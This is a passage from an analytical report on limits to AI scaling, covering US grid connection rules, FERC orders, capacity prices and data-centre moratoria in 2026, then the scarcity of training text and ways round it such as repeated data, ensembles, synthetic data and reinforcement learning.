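Texas tried to discourage speculative requests with Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that requires large electricity users to show that they control their site, accept terms for cutting their use in emergencies, and pay at least $100,000 for the connection study. Knuhtsen and colleagues say speculative filings then began to slow. But the data centres in ERCOT's queue more than doubled between October and April, so the effect was either late or small. For a 1 GW site, the minimum fee is only $100 per megawatt. From January 2027, Virginia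 will require collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). The same site could then need up to $1.5 billion in collateral, and few developers would put up that much for a connection they might not use.

### What the federal regulator has done

In October 2025 the US Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting large users to the interstate grid. FERC opened a proceeding but did not write a national rule. On 18 June 2026 it sent separate orders to six regional grid operators, telling each to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. It did not send one to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, because the Texas grid is mostly outside FERC's authority.

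The law firm Willkie argues in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) that orders to grid operators carry less risk of litigation than a single rule. They also let FERC put pressure on each operator. David LaCerte of FERC said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026).

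Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the proposals that all six operators have now filed. New England's operator would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply with them. California's would leave local utilities in charge. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the central United States, would keep an existing service that lets large users connect early if they accept interruptible service for up to seven years. FERC still has to rule on the proposals, so most of the reform has not taken effect 14 months after the Energy Department's request.

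PJM's proposal matters most because so many data centres are in its region. PJM would study new power stations and large users together in a 12-month process, about half as long as the present one. It expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first studies would finish in late 2028. If upgrades took another 21 months, those sites would get power in the second half of 2030. The new process could help in the early 2030s but will do almost nothing for the data centres due in 2027 and 2028.

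PJM also proposes three services that would let a site connect sooner if it agrees to cut its use at certain times. It wants these to start on 16 March 2027, so they could make a difference much earlier. But on 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's previous plan, including an interim service and rules for users that bring their own new capacity. Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) that FERC found PJM's plan for cutting off users without matching generation intruded on states' authority and might be discriminatory.

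Another part of the proposal would make it harder to combine grid power with onsite generation. With some exemptions, a customer could subtract no more than 50 MW of its own generation from its total power demand. A 1 GW site with a 1 GW power plant would count as a 950 MW user, even if it rarely drew power from the grid.

### New power stations and lines

Even an instant connection study would not help if the grid had no power to sell. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the dependable capacity available to new users on American grids, after reserves, to fall below zero by 2027.

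PJM buys dependable capacity in auctions, paying power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 and $325, the maximum allowed, for 2028/29. Even at that price, PJM got 6,831 MW less than it needed, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026). Its reserve margin was 14.4%, below its 20% target.

The capacity price is a burden for households but not for AI companies. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for a 1 GW data centre costs about $119 million a year, or about 1% of the roughly $10 billion cost of its building and equipment. In New Jersey, the state regulator called capacity prices the main reason that household electricity bills rose by $23 to $28 a month in June 2025. AI companies could easily outbid other users for existing capacity, but that would not increase the supply.

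PJM wants to fill the gap with a special purchase of about 6.8 GW of new supply, at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. FERC accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months, mainly because households might have to pay for data centres' growth. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Energy Department also urged PJM, in a filing, to track whether each project goes ahead, so that the right customers pay for the new plants. A 1 GW data centre that paid the maximum price itself would spend about $203 million a year, or 2% of the cost of its building and equipment.

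But the new plants don't have to open until June 2032. Some could open sooner through a fast track that FERC approved for power stations in June 2026 (Troutman Energy Report), but it takes only a limited number of projects. In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW.

New transmission lines could bring in power from regions with more to spare, but the lines take about ten years to build, and a state that gains little from one can block it. Heatmap, an energy news site, describes a line to Maryland that Pennsylvania's utility regulator opposed because it expected electricity bills in Pennsylvania to rise. A bipartisan permitting bill in Congress would make lines easier to build. According to Heatmap, the bill was waiting for a House vote in May 2026, and critics were calling it a gift to data centres. Even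 if Congress passed it in 2027, few of the lines it helped would open before 2030.

### Who pays for upgrades

Regulators increasingly make data centres pay for the equipment they need. Pennsylvania's new model rules use a "but for" test, according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026). A data centre pays the full cost of any upgrade the utility would not have needed without it, even if others benefit. It also has to sign up for at least five years after an initial three to five years in which its demand grows.

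SPP would spread the cost of upgrades across the region's customers, up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. The $25 million limit applies to any site above 50 MW. A 1 GW data centre that needed $300 million of upgrades would pay $275 million itself, or about half a percent of its construction cost.

The length of the commitment may deter developers more than the price. Nieboer compared ten sets of utility terms for large users and found that eight charge for 70% to 90% of the contracted demand over 10 to 20 years, whether or not the customer uses it. Chips may last only three to six years, so the customer is betting that it will still want the site for several later generations of chips. Rystad Energy thinks these terms will affect speculative projects more than temporary pauses on permits will, and it had already removed most speculative projects from its forecast.

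Delay costs a serious developer far more than posting collateral. Nieboer's firm, Enverus, estimates that a site whose hardware has arrived but has no power loses $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt in a year. The collateral required in Virginia is at most $1.5 million per megawatt, and the developer gets it back if it keeps to the contract. Stricter payment rules may therefore speed up the build-out for the strongest companies by removing speculative projects that would otherwise delay them.

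### Power for all but a few hours a year

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University made the best-known case for flexible connections in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They used hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grids that serve about 95% of American peak demand. They treated each grid's past summer and winter peaks as the most it could supply in those seasons. They then added the same amount of new demand to every hour and assumed the new users would cut back whenever the total exceeded the limit. They raised this amount until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity the new users could have consumed in a year.

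Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW and gains data centres that use 10 GW. Other customers use more than 90 GW in only 50 hours of the year, and they average 94 GW in those hours. The data centres then have to cut their use by an average of 4 GW for 50 hours, or 200 GWh in total. That is 0.23% of the 87,600 GWh they would have used by running at full power all year.

Norris and colleagues found that the 22 grids had room for 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their electricity, 98 GW if they gave up 0.5%, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. A loss of 0.25% equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, though most of the cuts would be partial and spread over more hours. For a 1 GW data centre that costs $10 billion a year, that loss comes to about $25 million a year, compared with $10 billion for waiting a year for power.

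Norris and colleagues compared total supply with total demand on each grid but did not model the power lines connecting them, so the study doesn't show that data centres could connect anywhere. A region can have 5 GW to spare while the substation nearest the site has none. The developer then needs either a different site or the upgrades that flexibility was supposed to avoid.

The study's method also assumes that power stations are available all year, but operators repair many of them in spring and autumn, when demand is usually low. In autumn 2026, PJM issued an emergency alert when warm weather arrived with about 62 GW of capacity out for maintenance. Prices passed $1,000 per megawatt-hour. New data centres that ran steadily through those months would leave less time for repairs, or would have to cut their power use on more days than the study suggests.

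Data-centre owners also have to be willing to cut their power use. PJM's proposed services would require them to do so within five minutes of an instruction. A customer that failed once would lose service for 120 days, and a second failure would end the service. For a 1 GW site, going without power for that long would waste about $3.3 billion of buildings and equipment. Few owners would take that risk without batteries or backup generators, so flexible connections still depend on some of the equipment that onsite power needs.

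SPP has proposed a service that would let users connect without waiting for new lines if they shut down whenever the local price passed $25 per megawatt-hour. Few AI developers will want it, because they could have to shut down far more often than a few dozen hours a year.

Even if local lines and maintenance cut the Duke estimate in half, the remaining 38 GW would equal about two and a half years of growth in dependable capacity, at the current rate of about 15 GW a year. The gain would come only once, because the grid would again need new power stations after flexible users had taken up the spare capacity in hours of low demand.

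### Consent as a limit of its own

A project can have money, chips and a power supply and still fail to open because a public body refuses permission. For example, the pipeline for Project Jupiter, the OpenAI campus in New Mexico, is late. The State Land Office refused to let it cross state land, and FERC's staff objected because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis expected the campus to get its first power in 2029. By August it expected the first gas in spring 2027, which shows how uncertain forecasts are when they depend on officials' decisions.

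Opposition to data centres comes from both parties. Gallup found that 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans are strongly opposed, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. In June 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, asked lawmakers to regulate data centres aggressively, as Teirstein and Yoder reported in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (2026). One tracker's count of active local moratoria rose from 55 in April to 183 in August, according to Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*.

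Counting local data center moratoria greatly overstates their effect. SemiAnalysis compared each one with the projects it might delay, as Tom's Hardware reported in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). About 21 GW of projects were in the affected areas, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, were likely to be late. Michigan had 45 moratoria and almost no affected projects. A moratorium usually stops new applications without cancelling earlier approvals. It delays a project only if it covers the site and the proposed use, and is in force when the developer needs permission. Even then, a project already held up by a lawsuit or a late transformer may lose no additional time.

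The 2.3 GW did not include the restrictions in Texas, which were much broader. ERCOT stopped approving new connections for large data centres in August, and the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing them permits in September. About half of the planned capacity in Texas is at sites that would generate some or all of their own power, and these sites also needed the environmental permits. A SemiAnalysis analyst had said he would worry about a strict statewide moratorium that covered off-grid projects.

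The environmental regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November, but ERCOT's pause continues. ERCOT must submit an audit report to the state by 10 December, and the utility regulator meets on 17 December.

### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships, and Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott in Texas. She has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until lawmakers pass protections. Nieboer reports that limits on data centres won 44 of 45 local votes, and that median support was about 77% whichever party's presidential candidate a county had backed.

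Analysts have published very different figures for the capacity at risk. Rystad Energy says that Democratic governors will lead states with 77% of the capacity announced for 2027 to 2030, but many of those governors want data centres to pay their own costs rather than to halt construction. Goldman Sachs puts 45% of planned capacity in states where Democrats are likely to add restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), a partisan account. An adviser quoted in Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* puts 26% in states whose new governor plans an immediate halt. None of these percentages accounts for approvals that projects already have, and only 16% of the capacity Rystad expects to open in 2027 and 2028 still needs approval.

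Rystad Energy expects a new Texas pause to delay about 3 GW of capacity if it lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027. The delay grows to about 7 GW if officials then take six to eight months to issue permits instead of two. Another year of pauses would delay more than 10 GW. By comparison, slow construction is already pushing nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 past the planned year.

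A national moratorium would be far more serious. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would bar anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a long list of protections, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile opinion piece. NBC News projects that Democrats will hold 54 Senate seats, with two others undecided. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 Senate votes, so the bill has little chance while Donald Trump is president.

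Opposition can also slow the build-out by frightening investors. Two days after the election, an index of companies that rent out GPUs fell 12% by midday, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for 2027. A company that lost its financing this way would appear to be limited by money, even though the original cause was difficulty getting permission to build.

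SemiAnalysis has also paid more attention to what follows the moratoria. Posts collected by PulseAugur describe the moratoria as a small part of a broader regulatory shift, because they expire but give officials time to write permanent laws. State legislators have introduced 445 bills on data centres and large users so far in 2026, compared with 57 in 2024. New laws would have the most effect from 2028, since most projects due in 2027 already have their approvals. SemiAnalysis estimates that nearly 30% of the capacity due in 2028 is in Texas.

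### Will 50 GW open in 2027?

Just before the elections, *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast that 50 GW of data centres would open in 2027. This figure is probably global, because the paper discusses the global build-out and SemiAnalysis's forecast for the United States was 38 GW. The investor Brad Gerstner, responding to an earlier forecast of 43 GW, guessed about 25 GW.

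Much of the disagreement about how soon data centres will get power comes from counting projects at different stages together. An announced project may have no customer or equipment. A project under construction has funding committed, but it may open late or in phases. Only energised capacity can run chips. At the end of 2025, Nebius's New Jersey site had about 25 MW energised, although its developer had promised 100 MW.

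| Stage | Capacity | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 300 GW | US, 2027 to 2030, whole facilities, Rystad Energy |
| Announced and likely to open | 121 GW | The same, after allowing for risk |
| Under construction | 60 GW | SemiAnalysis, October 2026 |
| In advanced construction | More than 24 GW | 40 campuses due in 2027, SemiAnalysis |
| Buildings going up | 22 GW | US, due in 2027, computers only, SemiAnalysis |
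| Energised during 2026 | 21 GW | SemiAnalysis's June forecast for the US |

Projects due soon are much more likely to open. Rystad Energy expects about 72 of the 109 GW planned for 2027 and 2028 to open, or two-thirds, but only 49 of the 191 GW planned for 2029 and 2030, or about a quarter. The 72 GW averages 36 GW a year, of which the computers would get about 28 GW if overheads are like those at the sites Epoch AI tracks. That is about a quarter less than SemiAnalysis's figure of 38 GW for 2027.

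SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, reports in *Placing the Bust* (2026) that land had not been cleared for 39% of the American capacity due in 2027, or roughly 14 GW. This implies a total of about 36 GW, with work visible at about 22 GW. SemiAnalysis also counts 22 GW with buildings going up, but it says the remaining 16 GW mostly has financing and that work on the sites is under way. The matching 22 GW figures may be partly luck, since the two firms might define capacity differently, but they suggest that the firms disagree mainly about the last 14 to 16 GW.

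Some of those late starters could still open in 2027, since xAI's first Colossus and the 50 MW in New Jersey each took less than a year. But most developers are slower than xAI, and a site that starts in early 2027 also needs its power supply to be ready. SemiAnalysis points out that its forecasts for 2026 barely changed in six months, but a steady forecast can still be wrong, so the amount of capacity that has opened will be a better test.

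The speed of grid connections and local permission affects which constraint binds first. If 50 GW of data center capacity opened worldwide, N3 chips would fill only 17 to 28 GW, leaving the rest empty unless older chips and ordinary servers filled it. SemiAnalysis raises this possibility in its article's subtitle, "The Shortage Could Move to Chips". If only 25 GW opened, chips and sites would be about equally scarce.

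SemiAnalysis has since become less optimistic about demand for that space. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that on 13 November the firm cut its forecast for 2027 accelerator spending by 19%, and its forecasts for later years by more. It ranks slower revenue growth at AI developers and tighter financing above the elections as causes of the cuts.

### Decisions and openings to follow in 2027

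The thresholds below are judgements, several of them based on the forecasts above.

| When | Observation | Power is less likely to bind if | Power is more likely to bind if |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 17 December 2026 | ERCOT's pause on approvals | It ends by February | It is still in force in June |
| From 19 January | New Texas moratorium | It spares off-grid projects, or never starts | It stops air permits for off-grid projects |
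| Mid-March | FERC's ruling on PJM's flexible services | FERC approves them | FERC rejects them again |
| Next PJM auction | Shortfall in dependable capacity | It is below 3 GW | It is above 10 GW |
| November | Texas permits after the new rules | Officials issue them within two months | They take six months or more |
| End of 2027 | US capacity energised during the year, counting only computers | It exceeds 30 GW | It is below 22 GW |

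If less than 22 GW opened, some of the buildings already under construction would have missed their planned opening dates. If more than 30 GW opened, that would include at least half of the disputed capacity. A shortfall above 10 GW in PJM would mean that demand was still growing faster than new supply despite record prices.

The number of new moratoria would be a poor addition to the table, because forty more in counties without projects would have no effect, while a single one in Texas that lasted through 2028 could delay more than 10 GW.

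## How much training data further progress requires

A developer that wants more chips or electricity can pay suppliers to expand, though it may have to wait years, but no supplier can produce another internet's worth of text. Public web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text by predicting each next token. If both rates continue, a developer could have the money, chips and power for a larger training run but not enough new text.

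### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

Data efficiency is how much capability a model gains from a given amount of training data. Researchers usually measure an improvement by how much more data the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 400 million tokens to match what the new one learns from 200 million, the new one is twice as data-efficient.

Data efficiency and compute efficiency (the capability gained per FLOP) can move in opposite directions. A developer that trains on the same text eight times gets more out of the text, but uses eight times as much compute as training on it once.

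Synthetic data and reinforcement learning instead add to the supply of data. Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model tries many times to solve a maths problem or write a piece of code, for example, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Both methods use compute to make up for a lack of human writing.

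### From FLOP to tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C = 6 × N × D operations. In 2022, DeepMind found in its research on a model called Chinchilla that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing N with D ÷ 20 gives C = 0.3 × D², so D = √(C ÷ 0.3).

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, would need about 820 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed by 2024 contained about 15 trillion.

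In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, updated 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much public text exists. Google's index covers roughly 250 billion web pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token is about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the total at 510 trillion tokens. They thought developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without making their models worse, because much of the web is spam or badly written. They then raised the figure because developers can train on the same text several times, which gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for this estimate.

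The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repeated passes, so dividing 820 by 300 and concluding that fewer than three passes over the text would be enough counts repetition twice. An effective stock of 300 trillion tokens supports a run of 0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)², or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a seventh of the run Epoch AI had in mind. Text alone would be enough for the full run only if the effective stock were near the top of the interval.

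### What a repeated token is worth

If developers can use 10% to 40% of the 510 trillion tokens of unique text, they have 51 trillion to 204 trillion tokens, and would have to train on them 4 to 16 times to reach 820 trillion.

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to see how much repeating training data helps. In one comparison, they trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion fresh tokens and another of the same size on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, was only 0.5% higher. Beyond about 16 passes, more repetition added very little.

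"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" summarises its results on repeated training data in a formula. If U is the amount of unique text and r is the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective amount of data is U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))]. By this formula, four passes over the text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7U of unique text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over 10.5U. The effective amount could never exceed 16U, however many times the text was repeated.

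The formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition because it assumes that another pass over the data never does harm. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes made their models worse, and they point out that Muennighoff's team left out most such runs when fitting the formula.

Newer measurements of the value of repeated data are less encouraging. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the same text and compared each one with models trained on fresh text. For example, if a model that sees 1 billion tokens four times does as well as one that sees 3 billion fresh tokens once, the three extra passes added as much as 2 billion fresh tokens would have. Those passes contain 3 billion repeated tokens, so each was worth two-thirds of a fresh token.

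By this measure, each token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four to five passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared did worse than a single pass over the same text, nearly all of them in the most extreme conditions.

Chai and Xiong also used their fitted curves to estimate when extra compute stops helping altogether. With 500 million unique tokens, that point came at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. With a billion, it came at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes. In both cases the compute is about 10 × U² FLOP, where U is the number of unique tokens. This formula gives a rough limit for larger amounts of text.

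| Share of web text that is usable | Unique tokens | Passes needed, by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula | Largest useful run, from Chai and Xiong's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 trillion | No number is enough | 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 25% | 128 trillion | 8 | 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 40% | 204 trillion | 4 | 4.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The middle row suggests that public text would become too scarce at about the size of training run Epoch AI expected for 2030. The last column extrapolates from results at about a billion tokens to more than 100 trillion, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. It also assumes that developers keep the same training settings however often they repeat the text, though later experiments show that doing so is a mistake.

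How developers repeat the text also matters. Chai and Xiong got much worse results when they trained on one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next than when they spread the same repeats across the whole run. Repetition also did less harm when the text was varied than when it was predictable. Muennighoff's team found that when text is limited, adding Python code can help as much as doubling the data, even on tests that use only ordinary language.

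### Sparse models and longer training

Most developers train models on far more than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so a company with many users will accept a less efficient training run to get one. Villalobos and colleagues considered five times the Chinchilla ratio reasonable for leading models.

Sparse models raise the ratio further. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count towards the compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is 22 tokens per parameter in total, but 400 per active parameter. With the same compute, a sparse model can therefore train on much more text than a dense model of the same total size, which uses every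 parameter for every token.

The table applies three ratios to the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. The dates assume that the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024.

| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Largest run on 300 trillion tokens | When the largest run reaches that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 820 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Early 2029 |
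| 100 | 1,800 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | End of 2027 |
| 400 | 3,700 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | End of 2026 |

If leading developers train at DeepSeek's ratio, they should be running out of public text about now. That may be too pessimistic, because repeating text does less harm at high ratios. Chai and Xiong found that at 300 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens kept half their value until about the tenth pass, but they didn't test sparse models. Developers can also return to a lower ratio if text becomes scarce. Their models would then be larger and cost more to serve, so a data shortage would partly show up as higher demand for inference chips.

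### Images, private messages and paid writers

Besides public text, developers can train on images and video. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second is worth 22 tokens, they add 440 trillion tokens. Together with 300 trillion tokens of text, that would support a training run of 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But the 22 is a guess based on how compactly software can encode an image, and nobody knows whether a model learns as much about reasoning from a second of video as from 22 tokens of text.

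Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using this data would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. The data is also split among rival companies, and using it would seriously breach users' privacy.

A company could also pay people to write. The same researchers estimated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or almost 90 trillion tokens, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They dismissed this as uneconomical. The cost is now conceivable because the industry's yearly capital expenditure is approaching a trillion dollars, but it would buy only about a tenth of the 820 trillion tokens. A company would get much better value from buying small amounts of expert writing.

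### Spending compute to save data

Kim and colleagues asked what a developer should do if it had unlimited compute and very little text. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, using larger models and more passes over the text improved results at first, then worsened them because the models began to memorise the text. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero, fixed this by making memorising harder. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With this stronger weight decay, performance kept improving as models grew.

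Ensembles did better still. An ensemble is a group of models that start from different random numbers, train separately and then average their predictions. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the ordinary method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models raised the gain to 5.17 times.

Training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if each of its five models made 16 passes over the data, as the team's rule for ensembles suggests. That is about 11,000 times the roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP needed for a Chinchilla-style run on 200 million tokens.

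Leading developers won't have that much compute per token. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 128 trillion unique tokens would use only about 41 times as much compute as a Chinchilla-style run on the same text. Stronger weight decay might still help at that ratio, but large ensembles probably wouldn't.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, trained models on 100 million tokens and found that an earlier method gave its best result at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, then got worse with more compute. When they adjusted weight decay and learning rate as the models grew, and also added ensembles, results kept improving up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the most they tried.

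Their rule of thumb is that a second model is worth training once compute exceeds 14,000 × U^1.9. For 128 trillion tokens, that is about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 40 times the compute of the run expected in 2030. A developer with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would want an ensemble only if it had fewer than about 17 trillion tokens. The rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so it is weak evidence about the largest runs. But it suggests that ensembles will be more useful in fields with little data than in general pre-training.

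Researchers are also trying to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separately trained models with snapshots saved at different points in a single run.

### Why better data efficiency can raise or lower demand for chips

Repetition and ensembles improve data efficiency by using more compute. If developers relied mainly on these methods to cope with a shortage of text, each new model would need more chips and power, and limits on their supply would matter more.

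Better data selection can reduce the amount of data and compute a developer needs. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model performed best when its developers discarded about 90% of a web crawl. If a developer reaches the same capability with half the tokens and the same number of parameters, it needs half the compute. But the gains from selection have usually been modest, and a developer could use the saved compute to train a better model.

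Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models to generate text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run. This method used more compute for training but less for each answer, so for a popular product, the compute saved on inference could eventually exceed the extra compute spent on training.

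The same team also tried ensembles when training an already pre-trained model further on maths. Eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three maths tests as an ensemble. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens, with the dataset makers' settings, averaged 39.2%.

Estimates of algorithmic progress don't show which effect is larger. Villalobos and colleagues cite research finding that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.3 to 6.3. This measures compute efficiency, and nobody knows how much of the gain came from using data better. The cost of copying an existing capability can fall much faster, partly because later developers can train on the output of the model they are trying to match.

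Algorithmic progress would ease a data shortage but not remove it. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 2.5-fold, models improve as though compute were growing tenfold. If a lack of data stopped training runs from growing, only the 2.5-fold improvement would remain. That improvement might slow too, since there is some evidence, reported by Epoch AI, that researchers need growing amounts of compute to discover better methods.

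### Making data with a model

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training a model entirely on synthetic data would roughly double the compute required. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its best existing one, using only text written by the existing model. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that letting a model reason step by step improves its output about as much as ten times more training would, but generating that output also takes ten times as much compute.

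Under the Chinchilla rule, the existing model has about a third as many parameters as the new one. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the new model has N parameters and the existing model writes ten tokens for each finished one, producing a finished token takes about 2 × 10 × N ÷ 3, or just over 6N operations. Training on that token takes another 6N, so generating the data roughly doubles the total compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, a developer would need only six extra months to reach that total.

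If developers could generate every kind of text they need for training, the supply of data would depend on chips and power and would no longer be a separate limit. This might also ease the power shortage at individual sites, since generating text is easier to spread across several data centres than a training run is.

The weakest assumption is the one about the quality of synthetic data. Models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing and get worse, although mixing in human text reduces the problem, as Kim and colleagues found. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check it, for example by running code against tests. Legal arguments can't be checked this way. Another model can grade them, but if it makes mistakes, the quality of the data may stop improving however much compute is used.

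Reinforcement learning needs very little human writing. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 learned from tasks containing tens of millions of human-written tokens. The model generated trillions of tokens while attempting those tasks, or roughly 100,000 for each human-written token.

### Has pre-training reached its limit?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told an AI conference in December 2024 that pre-training as people knew it would end because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet. He mentioned synthetic data and AI agents among the possible successors to pre-training, and didn't predict an end to progress.

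Leading developers have been less worried. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited part of the improvement to better pre-training and said he saw no limit ahead. Google benefits if people believe this, and the pre-training gains could have come from better methods, cleaner data or more text.

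The two sides disagree less than it seems, because public text can run short, as Sutskever said, while models keep improving by other means. Epoch AI took this position in 2025, concluding that human-written text might run out before 2030 but that data as a whole would not. The main question is whether training on tasks that can be checked automatically also makes models better at work that can't be. If it does, a few million good problems could replace a great deal of text. Otherwise, progress could continue in maths and programming but slow in fields such as law and management.

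Toby Ord raises a different objection, that reinforcement learning yields very little information per unit of compute. In pre-training, a model can learn from every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may generate 10,000 tokens before receiving a signal of whether its answer was right, which carries at most one bit of information. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average attempt yields about 0.08 bits.

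Ord's objection shows that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, but not that the compute is poorly used. Learning whether a program works may be far more useful to a customer than learning the next word of a random web page, and more compute for reinforcement learning has continued to improve reasoning models. But this compute could grow much faster than the rest of training only while it was a small share of the total. Once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as developers can add chips and power.

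A shortage of text is likely to increase the compute needed for further progress, rather than leave developers with chips they can't use. The shortage would become a binding constraint on AI if synthetic data and reinforcement learning stopped producing improvements that customers would pay for.

### Disclosures and results to look for by early 2028

The thresholds below are judgements, some of them based on the estimates above.

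| When | Observation | Data is less likely to bind if | Data is more likely to bind if |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Unique tokens in the largest disclosed training dataset | There are more than 130 trillion | There are fewer than 50 trillion |
| During 2027 | Passes over the main text in a newly disclosed large run | There are four or fewer | There are more than eight |
| End of 2027 | Largest pre-training run, compared with a year earlier | It uses more than 3 times the compute | It uses less than 1.5 times |
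| During 2027 | Open models with at least 3 times their predecessor's pre-training compute, tested before reinforcement learning | They make at least 15% fewer errors | They make less than 5% fewer errors |
| Early 2028 | A developer's spending on training tasks and data in 2027 | It less than doubled | It more than quadrupled |
| Early 2028 | Gain from stronger weight decay on at least 100 billion unique tokens | It is worth twice as much data | It is worth less than 1.3 times |

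A dataset of 130 trillion unique tokens would exceed the middle estimate of usable web text. A low published token count is harder to interpret, because the companies that publish counts are mostly those that release open models, which tend to be smaller than the leading ones. The number of passes over the data during training would be more informative, but developers disclose it even less often.

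Slow growth in pre-training compute would suggest a data shortage only if the developer's total compute kept growing. If both slowed together, a shortage of chips, power or money would be a more likely cause.

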